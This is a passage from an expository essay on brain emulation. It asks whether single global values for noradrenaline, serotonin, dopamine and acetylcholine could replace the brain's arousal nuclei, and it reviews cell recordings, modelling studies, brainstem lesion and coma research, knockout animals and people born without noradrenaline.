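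Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allows an emulation to use different levels of detail in different parts of the system, provided that it keeps the relevant properties. They also distinguish a brain emulation from a mind emulation, which is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind. An emulated cortex with an arousal system reduced to a few numbers could qualify as a brain emulation even if it remained doubtful whether it was a mind emulation.

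They suggest deciding how much spatial detail a chemical needs by calculating how far and how fast it spreads, based on its size, its rate of diffusion and how quickly cells take it up again. For dopamine, they cite simulations in which a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, about the width of a cell body or two, and had a half-life of 100 milliseconds. A model of individual dopamine releases would therefore need a fine grid. Nitric oxide, a gas that also carries signals in the brain, spreads five to ten times as far, so a coarser grid would do.

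The scanning methods in the roadmap add another difficulty because they record the structure of a dead brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the neuromodulators diffusing through it may be lost. They think this would probably cause amnesia for the last moments before the scan, and they point out that people have recovered their identity after coma, and after near-drowning in cold water had temporarily stopped their brain activity. The builder would still have to choose a starting level for each neuromodulator, and if the emulation had moods, its first one would depend on those choices.

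Seventeen years later, modellers had made much more progress with wiring than with chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worm models that combine a nervous system, body and environment and reproduce basic behaviours. Fly models based on the complete adult wiring diagram correctly predict which neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. Models of larval zebrafish reproduce how the fish turns and swims to follow a moving scene. Modellers of mouse cortical circuits have inferred missing parts of the wiring. Most of this work leaves out neuromodulation.

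The fly results show that a model can get a good deal right with little or no neuromodulation. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to stimuli, so modelling them successfully is little evidence that a model can reproduce states that change how an animal responds to everything, such as sleep, hunger or alarm. A missing or simplified arousal system should matter most in those states. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. They also found that the field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation, and they recommend testing behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of neural activity.

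They consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they say that the functional importance of neuromodulators in particular is poorly understood. Their report deliberately leaves aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. They recommend collecting data on function, wiring and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and running experiments to find out which details matter. This would also be a good way to test simplified signals. A complete fly wiring diagram includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin, so a modeller could simulate those cells in one version of the fly, replace them with a single adjustable number in another, and see which behaviours differed between the two.

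## What does a global signal leave out?

One number per neuromodulator would accurately replace an arousal system if the activity of all the cells in a nucleus rose and fell together, their chemical spread evenly, its level changed slowly, each nucleus released one chemical with one effect, and there was no feedback from the cortex or the body. Experiments have cast doubt on all five assumptions, though not equally. Some differences between cells could average out before they reached the cortex, but leaving out others would give the cortex the wrong signal. Showing that the signal was wrong would not establish whether the error affected consciousness.

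### Cells that do not fire together

In anaesthetised rats, cells in the locus coeruleus mostly fire out of step with one another, even though it is the usual example of a nucleus that acts as a unit because its fibres spread so widely. *The Locus Coeruleus Is a Complex and Differentiated Neuromodulatory System* (Totah, Neves and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings of up to 52 cells at once, with 3,164 pairs compared in total. Only 15% of the pairs fired in step spontaneously, and only 16% did so when firing was evoked. The correlations between the cells' spike counts were close to zero. Even slow changes in firing rate, lasting from one second to over a minute, were out of step across the nucleus.

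Anaesthesia may have affected these figures. Even with weak synchrony, a single number could still work if every region of the cortex received fibres from a random sample of the nucleus, because the differences between cells would mostly cancel and each region would get about the same total. It fails if cells that behave differently also project to different places.

In mice, locus coeruleus neurons differ in which regions they project to. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus norepinephrine neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single cell's output fibre is extensive but largely confined to a subset of brain regions. Some of these fibres measured up to 73 centimetres with all their branches, several times the length of the mouse, according to The Transmitter's *Brain's blue spot possesses unexpected structure-function ties*. Cells at the top of the nucleus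 project to the cortex, cells in the middle to the cerebellum, and cells at the bottom to the spinal cord.

The groups also carry different information. Su and colleagues gave mice a task in which they had to keep learning from the results of their choices. The upper cells that project to the cortex fired more when a mouse switched choices and also responded to reward prediction errors. The lower cells had higher background activity when mice ignored signals that a reward might be available. Averaging activity over the whole nucleus would mix a learning signal with one closer to disengagement.

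In an emulation of only the cortex, a single noradrenaline value could follow the upper cells of the locus coeruleus and ignore the rest, which would be more accurate than an average over the nucleus. But the cells that influence the cortex may not form a single group. *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus* (Noei, Zouridis et al., 2022) linked different groups of locus coeruleus cells to different cortical states.

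Some evidence supports using a global signal. *Multiple-level organizational logic of the locus coeruleus-norepinephrine system in structure and function*, a study of larval zebrafish, describes locus coeruleus cells that differ in shape but are physiologically comparable. Arousal also seems to have a brain-wide component. Martinez de Paz, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone*, used ultrasound to follow blood flow in mouse brains and saw a wave across the brain when arousal changed, whether or not a stimulus had caused the change. One number might track that wave quite well, but as the paper's title indicates, it would be a mistake to label that number "noradrenaline".

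How well a global signal fits may also depend on how awake someone is. In *Multimodal state-dependent connectivity analysis of arousal and autonomic centers*, Pourmotabbed, Martin and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain waves and functional scans at the same time. When people were drowsy, activity in most of the arousal nuclei was more strongly linked to activity in the brain as a whole. When they were alert, the strongest links were to networks for attention, internal thought and hearing. These are correlations, but they suggest that a single value is a better approximation when someone is drowsy than when they are alert.

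### Serotonin cells that respond in opposite ways

The problem is worse for serotonin. Ren and colleagues reported in 2018 that dorsal raphe serotonin cells projecting to the amygdala respond to unpleasant events in the opposite way to those projecting to the frontal cortex. The review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes a similar split between nuclei. Activating serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe had reward-related effects, while manipulating those in the median raphe had aversive ones. Using one serotonin value for both nuclei would average two signals with opposing effects on behaviour.

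An average firing rate can hide opposite changes in different groups of cells. Suppose two equally large groups of serotonin cells both fire 5 times a second, and something unpleasant happens. The group that projects to the amygdala speeds up by 4 spikes a second and the group that projects to the frontal cortex slows down by 4, so the average stays at 5.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
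| Group A (to the amygdala) | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Group B (to the frontal cortex) | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A global signal based on the average would not change, although the amygdala's input has almost doubled and the frontal cortex's has fallen by four fifths. Giving each region the right receptors would not help, because receptors can only respond to a change that reaches them. If group A made up 60% of the cells, the average would rise by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 spikes a second. The amygdala would then receive a fifth of the increase it should have, and the frontal cortex would receive an increase instead of a decrease.

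Using two serotonin values instead of one is an obvious fix, but it is hard to say how many would be enough. According to *Molecular and anatomical organization of the dorsal raphe nucleus*, researchers have not agreed on how to define the subsystems, and the fibres of different types of serotonin cell probably overlap even when they serve different functions. A builder therefore could not simply divide the nucleus into two regions and give each its own value.

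Even one number per target region may be too few. *Distinct serotonergic pathways to the amygdala underlie separate behavioral features of anxiety* (2022) describes two sets of dorsal raphe cells that project to the same part of the mouse amygdala. One set targets a type of inhibitory cell and responds to anxiety-provoking stimuli such as bright open spaces. The other targets the excitatory pyramidal cells and responds to social stimuli. A single serotonin level for this part of the amygdala would therefore lose the difference between the two inputs, just as a global signal loses differences between regions.

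### Diffuse or synaptic release

The single number also depends on what happens after release. In July 2026, Newcastle University's *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* announced simulations that favoured precise signalling from synapse to synapse over diffuse release, and said this resolved a long-standing debate. The paper itself supports a narrower claim, which concerns only acetylcholine's suppression of the slow delta waves typical of deep sleep.

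In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) examined tissue from two-week-old rats, taken from the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hind leg. They counted varicosities, the small swellings along a fibre where it is thought to release its chemical. They then added release sites at the measured density to the Blue Brain Project's 163,528-neuron model of this tissue. In the model, acetylcholine came from 281 simplified fibres that ran straight up through the layers of the cortex.

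They built two versions. In the synaptic version, each release site acted on one spot on one neuron, and each fibre affected about 300 neurons on average. In the diffuse version, each site acted on every branch of every responsive neuron within 5 micrometres, with an effect that weakened with distance, and each fibre reached about 7,100 neurons. The effect also lasted longer, with a decay time of about 609 milliseconds instead of 241.

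Each simulation began with the tissue in a sleep-like state. Colangelo and colleagues then activated the fibres about 20 times a second for two seconds. Synaptic release from all the fibres reduced delta-wave power by 68%. Diffuse release reduced it by 78% with only a tenth of the fibres active, and by 99% with nine tenths active. Stimulating acetylcholine cells in live animals does not suppress slow waves as completely, so Colangelo and colleagues concluded that synaptic release fits the animal results better. They add that weak diffuse release would fit too, which the university's announcement omits.

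The result depends partly on how strong each kind of release was. A fibre in the diffuse version reached more than 20 times as many neurons, and Colangelo and colleagues attribute its greater effect largely to this. They also did not model the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine between cells, which would limit how far the chemical spreads. The simulations are therefore evidence against strong diffuse release of acetylcholine, but they don't settle the debate. They also provide little evidence about the other chemicals. Colangelo and colleagues simulated dopamine and serotonin too, but knew of no recordings of their network effects in this part of the cortex to check the results against. They did not simulate noradrenaline, and researchers have also disagreed about how it is released, according to *Spike-Dependent Dynamic Partitioning of the Locus Coeruleus Network through Noradrenergic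 Volume Release*.

Their measurements do show that diffuse release need not be even. Averaged over the six layers, there was about one acetylcholine release site for every 2,600 cubic micrometres of tissue. A sphere with a radius of 5 micrometres has a volume of

(4/3) × π × 5³ ≈ 524 cubic micrometres

so even if none of the spheres overlapped, they would fill only about a fifth of the tissue. The other four fifths would be out of reach of any release site. A neuron's branches extend through many such spheres, so the cell as a whole might still receive something close to the average. But a single synapse would not, and Colangelo and colleagues cite experiments in which acetylcholine strengthened specific cortical synapses instead of acting on everything nearby. They also cite a study of the mouse hippocampus that found uniform acetylcholine signals across hundreds of micrometres. One value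 per region could be a good approximation in the hippocampus and a poor one in the cortex.

### Slow levels and fast bursts

A level that rises in the morning and falls at night captures part of what the nuclei do. *Differential locus coeruleus–hippocampus interactions during offline states* reports that locus coeruleus cells in seven rats fired an average of 1.70 times a second during waking, 0.51 in non-REM sleep and 0.014 in REM sleep, or about once every 70 seconds. A scheduled setting could copy these three averages, but it would need separate values for each chemical. In REM sleep the cortex is highly active while the locus coeruleus is almost silent, and a single "arousal" level can't describe both.

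A signal that carries only the average activity of serotonin cells leaves out their brief bursts of firing. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015), in *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, recorded dorsal raphe cells in mice during alternating periods of reward and punishment. They identified the serotonin cells by giving them a protein that made them respond to light. Many of these cells changed their steady firing rate over minutes, depending on whether rewards or punishments were coming. Most also fired a quick burst when a punishment arrived, and some did so at a cue that predicted a reward. The same nucleus therefore signals both the general situation and individual events.

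Slow and fast changes in locus coeruleus activity can accompany opposite changes in how correlated cortical cells are. *Context-dependent relationships between locus coeruleus firing patterns and coordinated neural activity* (Joshi, Gold and Rich, 2022) reports recordings from the locus coeruleus and anterior cingulate cortex of awake monkeys. When baseline activity in the locus coeruleus increased, pairs of cortical cells tended to become less correlated. When an outside event triggered a brief locus coeruleus response, the pairs became more correlated. Both changes were largely independent of how fast the individual cortical cells were firing. A rule such as "more noradrenaline, less correlation" would therefore fail for the brief responses.

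None of this requires more than one value at a time. A responsive global signal could include bursts if it updated every few milliseconds and the cortical model responded correctly to their timing. But it can't send the bursts to the right places.

### More than one chemical, and more than one effect

The locus coeruleus releases dopamine as well as noradrenaline, as in Wilmot and colleagues' fear experiment. *Modulation of the Neurovascular Unit by the Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine System* reports that it also releases neuropeptide Y, a small protein-like messenger, and that researchers know little about what dopamine or neuropeptide Y does when these cells release it. The dorsal raphe is also rich in neuropeptides, and *The role of dorsal raphe nucleus neuropeptides in reward and aversion* (Braden and Castro, 2025) reviews how they may contribute to both. A builder could give each extra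 chemical its own number, but would soon have many more than four.

The mixture can also change. PsyPost's *Neurobiologists uncover brain mechanisms behind generalized fear* describes experiments in which researchers gave mice foot shocks of different strengths and tested whether dorsal raphe cells switched from making excitatory glutamate to inhibitory GABA. They compared this with how much the mice froze, both where the shocks had happened and in an unfamiliar place. If a bad experience can change which transmitter a cell releases, an accurate replacement has to change which transmitter it sends as well as how much.

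One chemical can also have opposite effects on different cells. In Colangelo and colleagues' model, based on published recordings, acetylcholine excites pyramidal cells in the two deepest layers of the cortex and inhibits those in the layers above. Serotonin inhibits many pyramidal cells but excites several types of inhibitory cell. The direction of an effect can be uncertain, since different laboratories have reported that acetylcholine excites pyramidal cells, inhibits them, does one and then the other, or has no effect.

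A single global serotonin level can excite one cell and inhibit its neighbour if both cells in the emulation have the right receptors, so opposite effects alone are not a reason to reject a global signal. The emulation loses these opposite effects if its builder turns the level into one uniform change, such as higher gain or less adaptation everywhere.

### What receptor maps can fix

Modellers have tested how far receptors can go towards making a single number accurate. Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps*, used a model with 90 brain regions and a map of the serotonin 2A receptor, the main target of LSD. The map came from scans of 210 healthy people. In simplified form, the gain of region i in their model is

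gain(i) = g₀ + s × R(i)

where g₀ is the ordinary gain, R(i) is the density of the receptor in that region, and s is one number for the whole brain. If s is 0.2, a region with a density of 1 gains an extra 0.2 and a region with a density of 0.3 gains an extra 0.06.

They first set s to zero and adjusted the strength of the connections between regions until the model matched scans of people who had taken a placebo. Then they changed only s to match scans of people on LSD. The best value was about 0.2. When they kept that value and shuffled the receptor densities among the regions 200 times, the match was significantly worse. Maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the molecule that reabsorbs serotonin also did worse, and a uniform map did worst of all. Cruzat, Cabral and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mechanisms of the non-linear interactions between the neuronal and neurotransmitter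 systems* that only a model allows this kind of test, because nobody can rearrange the receptors in a living brain.

The study is good evidence against using a number that has the same effect everywhere, but its model did succeed with a single number combined with a map. LSD is a favourable case, however, because the bloodstream carries the drug throughout the brain, making it close to a global signal. Serotonin from the raphe is released by particular cells along particular fibres, so the model's success with LSD does not show that it would do as well with a natural event that raises serotonin in one region and lowers it in another.

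Most chemicals also need more than one map. *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action* describes a model of atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline and dopamine signalling by slowing the reabsorption of noradrenaline. The model combines maps of several receptors for the two chemicals. None of the individual receptor settings differed between the drug and placebo, so a builder who fitted one receptor at a time could have concluded that the drug had no effect. The overall pattern across the settings did differ, and with the drug it moved closer to the receptors' binding strengths measured in the laboratory.

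### Signals that flow back

In Deco and colleagues' model, s stays the same throughout a run, whatever the simulated cortex is doing. Real nuclei receive constant feedback. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* (Breton-Provencher, Drummond and Sur, 2021) reviews the input that the locus coeruleus gets from widespread brain regions. Signals from the heart and gut also reach the locus coeruleus through the vagus nerve and the medulla.

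Research on stress suggests how specific the feedback can be. Animals that cannot control a stressor later show behavioral changes that depend on the dorsal raphe, but being able to control the stressor protects against these changes. One proposal is that when an animal has control, its medial prefrontal cortex directly inhibits serotonin cells in the raphe. If so, two animals could receive identical shocks but have different serotonin responses because one had learned that it could stop the shocks. A stand-in that calculated serotonin from the shocks alone would produce the same response for both.

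Suppose that a disturbance would raise activity in the cortex by 1 unit if serotonin stayed constant, that each unit of extra activity raises serotonin by 0.5, and that each unit of extra serotonin lowers activity by 0.5. If x is the final change in activity, then serotonin rises by 0.5x, and

x = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5x, so x = 0.8

With serotonin fixed at its old level, the emulation's response would be 1 instead of 0.8, which is 25% too large. If serotonin raised activity instead of lowering it, the correct response would be about 1.33, so the emulation's response of 1 would be too small. A fixed setting can therefore distort the cortex's response to a disturbance even if the setting was correct beforehand.

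Kringelbach and colleagues' *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems* (2020) uses a whole-brain model with feedback to study psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, which also acts on the serotonin 2A receptor. In the model, neuronal activity affects serotonin release, and serotonin in turn affects the neurons. Without this coupling, the model did not reproduce the drug's effects well. Medical Xpress' *Using a biophysically realistic whole-brain model to explain impact of psilocybin* (2020) reports that both directions were necessary and that without either one, psilocybin had little impact on the brain, but the researchers removed the coupling only from a model.

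The LSD model worked without feedback, so two-way coupling isn't necessary for every purpose. The two studies used different drugs, participants and equations, so comparing them can't show how much accuracy the coupling adds. Both studies also tested their models against patterns in brain scans, which are much too coarse to show whether each region receives the right amount of serotonin at the right moment.

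### Which stand-ins each finding rules out

A stand-in fails as an accurate copy if no choice of values would let it reproduce what the real nucleus does. By that test, the findings rule out the following:

| Finding | Fixed setting | Scheduled setting | Responsive global signal | Local stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing differs between waking, non-REM and REM sleep | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
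| Cells fire bursts in response to events | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible, if it updates quickly | Possible |
| The cortex and body influence the nuclei | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible for the overall level | Possible |
| Nuclei release several chemicals, perhaps in a changing mixture | Ruled out if the amounts vary | Ruled out if events change the amounts | Possible only with a value for each chemical | Possible |
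| Cells that project to different regions respond differently | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Different cells or synapses in one region receive different signals | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if each region gets one value per chemical |

The table doesn't include differences in receptors because they are properties of the cells that receive the signal, so they don't rule out any of the four.

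The responsive global signal fails only when different targets need different signals at the same moment. The evidence that this happens comes mostly from mice and rats, and nobody has measured how often it happens in people or how large the resulting errors would be. The local stand-in can avoid these errors, but only if it is made more detailed. To reproduce the two serotonin pathways into the amygdala, it would need a separate signal for each type of cell there. If acetylcholine acts on selected synapses in the cortex, the stand-in would also need to specify which ones.

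## What happens when these systems are damaged or missing?

A small stroke in the upper brainstem can put someone into a coma, which suggests that the cortex can't stay awake without something from the brainstem. Yet people born unable to make noradrenaline do well on most tests of thinking and report fairly ordinary moods, which suggests that the cortex can manage without at least one of the chemicals it normally receives. Both findings bear on how much a builder could leave out of an emulation. Most experiments in this area measured waking, and far fewer measured anything connected with feeling. Researchers can only infer whether an unresponsive animal experiences anything.

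### Cats with divided brainstems

In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats at different levels and recorded their brain waves. Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) describe the results in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*. When Bremer cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the cortex went on alternating between sleeping and waking rhythms. When he cut through the midbrain, the cortex produced the synchronised waves of deep sleep. Bremer thought that the cortex needs sensory signals to stay awake, and that the higher cut had blocked too many of them.

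Moruzzi and Magoun's experiments of 1949 pointed to a different explanation. Electrical stimulation had a waking effect at points from the medulla to the thalamus. Damage to the core of the midbrain abolished the effect, but damage to the sides, where the main sensory pathways run, did not. *Coma and other disorders of consciousness* reports that when surgeons cut the sensory pathways at the sides of the brainstem but spare its centre, animals do not fall into a coma and still respond correctly to learned signals. The cortex therefore seems to depend on the brainstem for something other than sensory information. Moruzzi and Magoun could not tell which cells supplied it, because they stimulated large areas at 50 to 300 pulses a second, far faster than most brainstem neurons fire.

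Later investigators narrowed down the region responsible by moving the cut. A cut just in front of the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face, caused coma, but a cut just behind them did not. To test whether the loss of facial sensation was the cause, another group angled the cut so that it separated the nerve from the brain but kept more of the upper pons. The cats stayed awake until a second, higher cut put them into a coma, so the critical tissue was a few millimetres of the upper pons.

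A cut through the upper brainstem also severs the fibres that run down from the cortex to the muscles, so these cats could not show by their movements whether they felt anything, and their brain waves are nearly all the evidence there is. *Coma and other disorders of consciousness* describes a similar difficulty in people with advanced tetanus, who can appear comatose although their perception is normal. If the cut ended all experience, it ended pleasant and unpleasant feelings along with everything else, so the result is not evidence about affect in particular.

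### Strokes that cause coma

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, compared scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had coma. In 29 of the 38 patients without coma, the damage lay outside the tegmentum, the rear part of the pons and midbrain that contains most of the arousal nuclei. The other nine patients without coma had damage to a very small part of the tegmentum on one side. Seven of the nine patients with coma had damage to both sides of the tegmentum. Four of the patients with coma had damage only in the pons, so a person can fall into a coma with an intact midbrain.

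The coma-causing strokes overlapped most in an area containing the locus coeruleus, the upper raphe nuclei, the parabrachial nucleus, the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus, part of the reticular formation, and the white matter between them. A stroke there can destroy several nuclei at once and cut fibres that are only passing through, so we can't tell from it which cells the patient needed to stay awake. It can also cause harm largely unrelated to arousal. Four of the coma patients developed dangerously high temperatures without an infection and died.

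Fischer (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, found a much smaller site by comparing 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. According to He and colleagues, the site measures about 2 cubic millimetres and lies in the upper pons, in front of the locus coeruleus and on the inner side of the parabrachial nucleus. Technology Networks' *Insight into the seat of human consciousness* reports that 10 of the 12 coma-causing lesions involved the site, compared with only one of the other 24. Two lesions caused coma without damaging the site, so it cannot be the only place in the brainstem where a lesion causes coma.

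Loss of consciousness from cortical damage also seems to involve this site. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 16 people whose cortical injuries had caused prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 who had lost it briefly and 64 who had not lost it at all. No single part of the cortex accounted for the difference. The best predictor of losing consciousness was injury to a part of the cortex whose activity, in healthy people, tends to fall when activity in the rear of the brainstem rises. The cortex and the arousal nuclei may therefore work as one circuit that fails when either end is damaged. That would be a problem for an emulation that copies one end and approximates the other.

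Brian Edlow's mapping work shows how the brainstem could influence the rest of the circuit. *Neuroanatomic connectivity of the human ascending arousal system critical to consciousness*, by Edlow, Takahashi and colleagues, traced the brainstem's connections in three adult brains. His group's 2024 map had submillimetre resolution and, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Brain Imaging Study Reveals Connections Critical to Human Consciousness* (2024), revealed previously unseen pathways linking the brainstem with the thalamus, hypothalamus, basal forebrain and cortex. Maps like this don't show which pathways a person needs.

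Research on injured patients helps with that second question but hasn't settled it. In a scanning study of people with severe head injuries, described by He and colleagues, the pathways from the brainstem to the thalamus and hypothalamus were reduced, but those to the basal forebrain were not. This result alone would suggest that the thalamic route matters most, but strokes in the thalamus severely impaired arousal only if the damage extended into the midbrain or pons. Rats that lose nearly all of the thalamus also still sleep and wake for normal amounts of time.

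### The search for the necessary cells

In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues reported that destroying the parabrachial nucleus and a neighbouring area on both sides put rats into what looked like a coma. The rats did not respond to gentle handling, and their cortex produced a monotonous rhythm slower than one wave a second. Destroying the nearby locus coeruleus, dorsal raphe or laterodorsal tegmental nucleus did not reduce waking. Large lesions of the basal forebrain, which receives many fibres from the parabrachial nucleus, had much the same effect as the parabrachial lesions. Fuller's group concluded that the essential route for arousal runs from the parabrachial area through the basal forebrain to the cortex.

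Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Zhou and colleagues treat the glutamate cells of the parabrachial area as central to arousal, and *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia* contrasts the coma after large parabrachial lesions with the small effects of destroying nearby acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin cells. Grady and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that nobody has yet identified the necessary neurons. The toxin in Fuller's experiment was supposed to kill only cells with a certain receptor but also killed others. When researchers genetically prevented parabrachial cells from releasing glutamate, ordinary waking declined only slightly. Other researchers have destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides to study taste or breathing, and did not report coma.

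If Fuller is right, a stand-in made up of noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine levels would leave out the input that keeps the cortex awake, since the parabrachial cells mainly release glutamate. An acetylcholine level might also be a poor replacement for the basal forebrain. In one set of mouse experiments, switching on the basal forebrain's acetylcholine cells did not change how long the animals were awake, but switching on its GABA-releasing cells greatly increased waking. Inhibiting the GABA-releasing cells cut waking by 30%. A second laboratory found that the acetylcholine cells did promote waking, so this question is also open.

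Grady and colleagues consider two explanations for why large cuts cause coma when the loss of any one cell type does not. Waking may depend on many groups of cells that can compensate for one another, or on one group in the upper pons that nobody has tested properly. They favour the second because waking disappears abruptly as the cut moves forward and because the lesions that cause coma in people cluster in one small area.

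The abruptness is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a system of many parts can also fail abruptly. Suppose that five groups of cells each supply 20 units of drive to the forebrain, which needs at least 50 to stay awake. Losing two groups leaves 60 units, so the animal stays awake. Losing a third leaves 40, and it falls into a coma. A cut that severed the fibres of several groups within a few millimetres would produce the same sudden change. The clustering of human lesions is harder to explain this way, unless the fibres of several groups run close together at that site.

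If cells do compensate for one another, a builder who looked at the evidence for one chemical at a time could make a serious mistake. In the example, each of the five groups is dispensable while the others remain, so the builder might wrongly conclude that all five can be left out together.

### Removing one chemical at a time

Geneticists and pharmacologists have removed most of the relevant chemicals one at a time. Grady and colleagues review the results, including those for orexin, a hypothalamic messenger that excites several of the arousal nuclei.

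| Chemical | How the animals lost it | Effect on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Histamine | Mice bred without the enzyme that makes it | A small decrease; they also fell asleep sooner after stress |
| Orexin | Mice bred without it | A largely normal total, but REM sleep intrudes into waking |
| Noradrenaline | Mice bred without the enzyme that makes it | Normal in one laboratory, two hours less a day in another |
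| Serotonin | Mice bred with almost none in the brain and spinal cord | More waking at room temperature, normal at 33 °C |
| Dopamine | Mice that can make it only when given a drug | Awake and responsive without the drug, but with little motivation; no long-term recordings of sleep |

Mice without serotonin have trouble keeping warm, and in a cool cage the cold keeps them awake. At a comfortable temperature they sleep normally. Indirect effects like this can mislead. Earlier researchers had reduced serotonin with drugs or lesions, seen that the animals slept less, and suspected that serotonin promoted sleep. An emulation with no simulated body temperature would not lose sleep from cold, but it might have other problems that nobody would notice in a mouse.

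Losing several systems together also has surprisingly little effect. Blanco-Centurion, Gerashchenko and Shiromani (2007), in *Effects of Saporin-Induced Lesions of Three Arousal Populations*, used three toxins to kill the acetylcholine cells of the basal forebrain, the histamine cells of the hypothalamus and the noradrenaline cells of the locus coeruleus in the same rats. Three weeks later, these rats were awake for as long each day as rats that had received only salt water. But they slept more around the time the lights went out, when rats normally become active.

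Blanco-Centurion and Shiromani (2008), in *Effects of lesions of three downstream targets of orexin/hypocretin neurons*, report on 44 rats. Those with lesions to all three targets had lost about 89% of the acetylcholine cells, 75% of the histamine cells and 93% of the noradrenaline cells. They had fewer brief awakenings than the other rats and switched less often between sleep and waking. Blanco-Centurion and Shiromani suggest that the three systems exist to rouse a sleeping brain quickly and to prepare it for attention, thought and, if necessary, fight or flight.

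The experiment shows that rats can be awake for a normal amount of time without all three of these systems, unless the surviving cells were enough. It doesn't show that an animal could lose every arousal system, because the rats still had their raphe nuclei, parabrachial nuclei, dopamine cells and brainstem acetylcholine cells. The three-week gap also gave these remaining systems time to compensate. Briefly silencing the locus coeruleus with light, which avoids that gap, reduced waking only slightly, so slow recovery can't be the whole reason its noradrenaline cells seem dispensable. Briefly silencing the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area with a drug reduced waking much more.

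### Staying awake when something matters

When one of these systems is damaged or silenced, animals can stay awake for less time in situations that would normally arouse them. Measuring total time awake can miss this difference, which is more relevant to affect. Mice without noradrenaline or without histamine fell asleep sooner than normal mice after mild stress. Rats that had lost most of their noradrenaline cells stayed awake for less time than usual when someone put unfamiliar objects in their cage, although their ordinary waking was unchanged. Mice with silenced dopamine cells were awake for much less time than normal in the presence of tasty food, a potential mate or the smell of a predator.

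*In vivo cell type-specific CRISPR knockdown of dopamine beta hydroxylase* describes a similar experiment in mice that had noradrenaline during development. Researchers injected a gene-editing tool into the locus coeruleus to disable the gene for the enzyme that makes noradrenaline. These mice were awake for less of the night, when mice are normally active. During the day, the researchers put bedding that smelled of rats into the cages for an hour. All the mice woke up and stayed awake for the first ten minutes. After that, the mice with the disabled gene went back to sleep, while those with the gene intact stayed awake.

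Sleep recordings cannot show whether an animal that dozes off near a predator's smell is less afraid, or just as afraid but unable to stay alert. But the result fits the idea that noradrenaline matters most when something important happens, which is when a fixed setting gives the wrong signal. An emulation with constant noradrenaline might be awake for a normal number of hours and still respond abnormally to danger.

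Serotonin may likewise influence affect separately from waking. In one experiment, activating serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe made mice sleep slightly more. The mice also spent more time in the exposed middle of an open space, which researchers usually take as a sign of reduced anxiety. The extra sleep may have been a by-product of this calming, since injections normally make mice anxious and keep them awake. The change in anxiety is probably the more important effect, and measuring only hours of waking would have missed it.

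### Slow waves in people who are awake

The best human evidence on blocking acetylcholine comes from atropine, a drug that blocks one of the two main types of acetylcholine receptor. High doses cause drowsiness and coma. Grady and colleagues report that people given lower doses had slow brain waves, low mood and trouble with complex mental tasks, but stayed awake and could hold a conversation.

This result is unusually informative because the people could talk. They were awake and conscious despite their slow brain waves, so slow waves alone don't prove that a cat or an emulation has no experience. Losing part of the acetylcholine signal changed how they felt and thought without ending their experience. But atropine reaches the whole body, and people may feel low because they are confused or physically unwell, so the change in mood doesn't show that acetylcholine is itself part of feeling.

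The opposite mismatch occurs under anaesthesia. *Cyclic and Sleep-Like Spontaneous Alternations of Brain State Under Urethane Anaesthesia* describes animals whose brain waves switch spontaneously between a slow state and an activated one that resembles waking or REM sleep. Reserpine, a drug that depletes noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine, did not affect the activated state or the switching. Adding atropine abolished both, so acetylcholine can apparently keep the brain waves activated when the other three are depleted. But the animals were anaesthetised throughout, so activated brain waves don't guarantee experience either.

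### People born without noradrenaline

People with a very rare genetic condition lack dopamine beta-hydroxylase, the enzyme that turns dopamine into noradrenaline, so they have no noradrenaline in the brain or the rest of the body. Their blood pressure falls sharply when they stand up, and they tire easily. Droxidopa, a drug the body can convert into noradrenaline without this enzyme, greatly relieves these symptoms.

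*Arousal, exploration and the locus coeruleus-norepinephrine system* (Jepma, 2011) reports the first systematic tests of thinking in this condition. At the time, doctors knew of only about 15 patients. Five of them took the tests once on droxidopa and once off it, and two of the five had never taken the drug before. Ten healthy people of similar age, sex and estimated IQ also took the tests, without the drug. Off the drug, the patients searched for objects on a screen and distinguished tones about as well as the healthy group.

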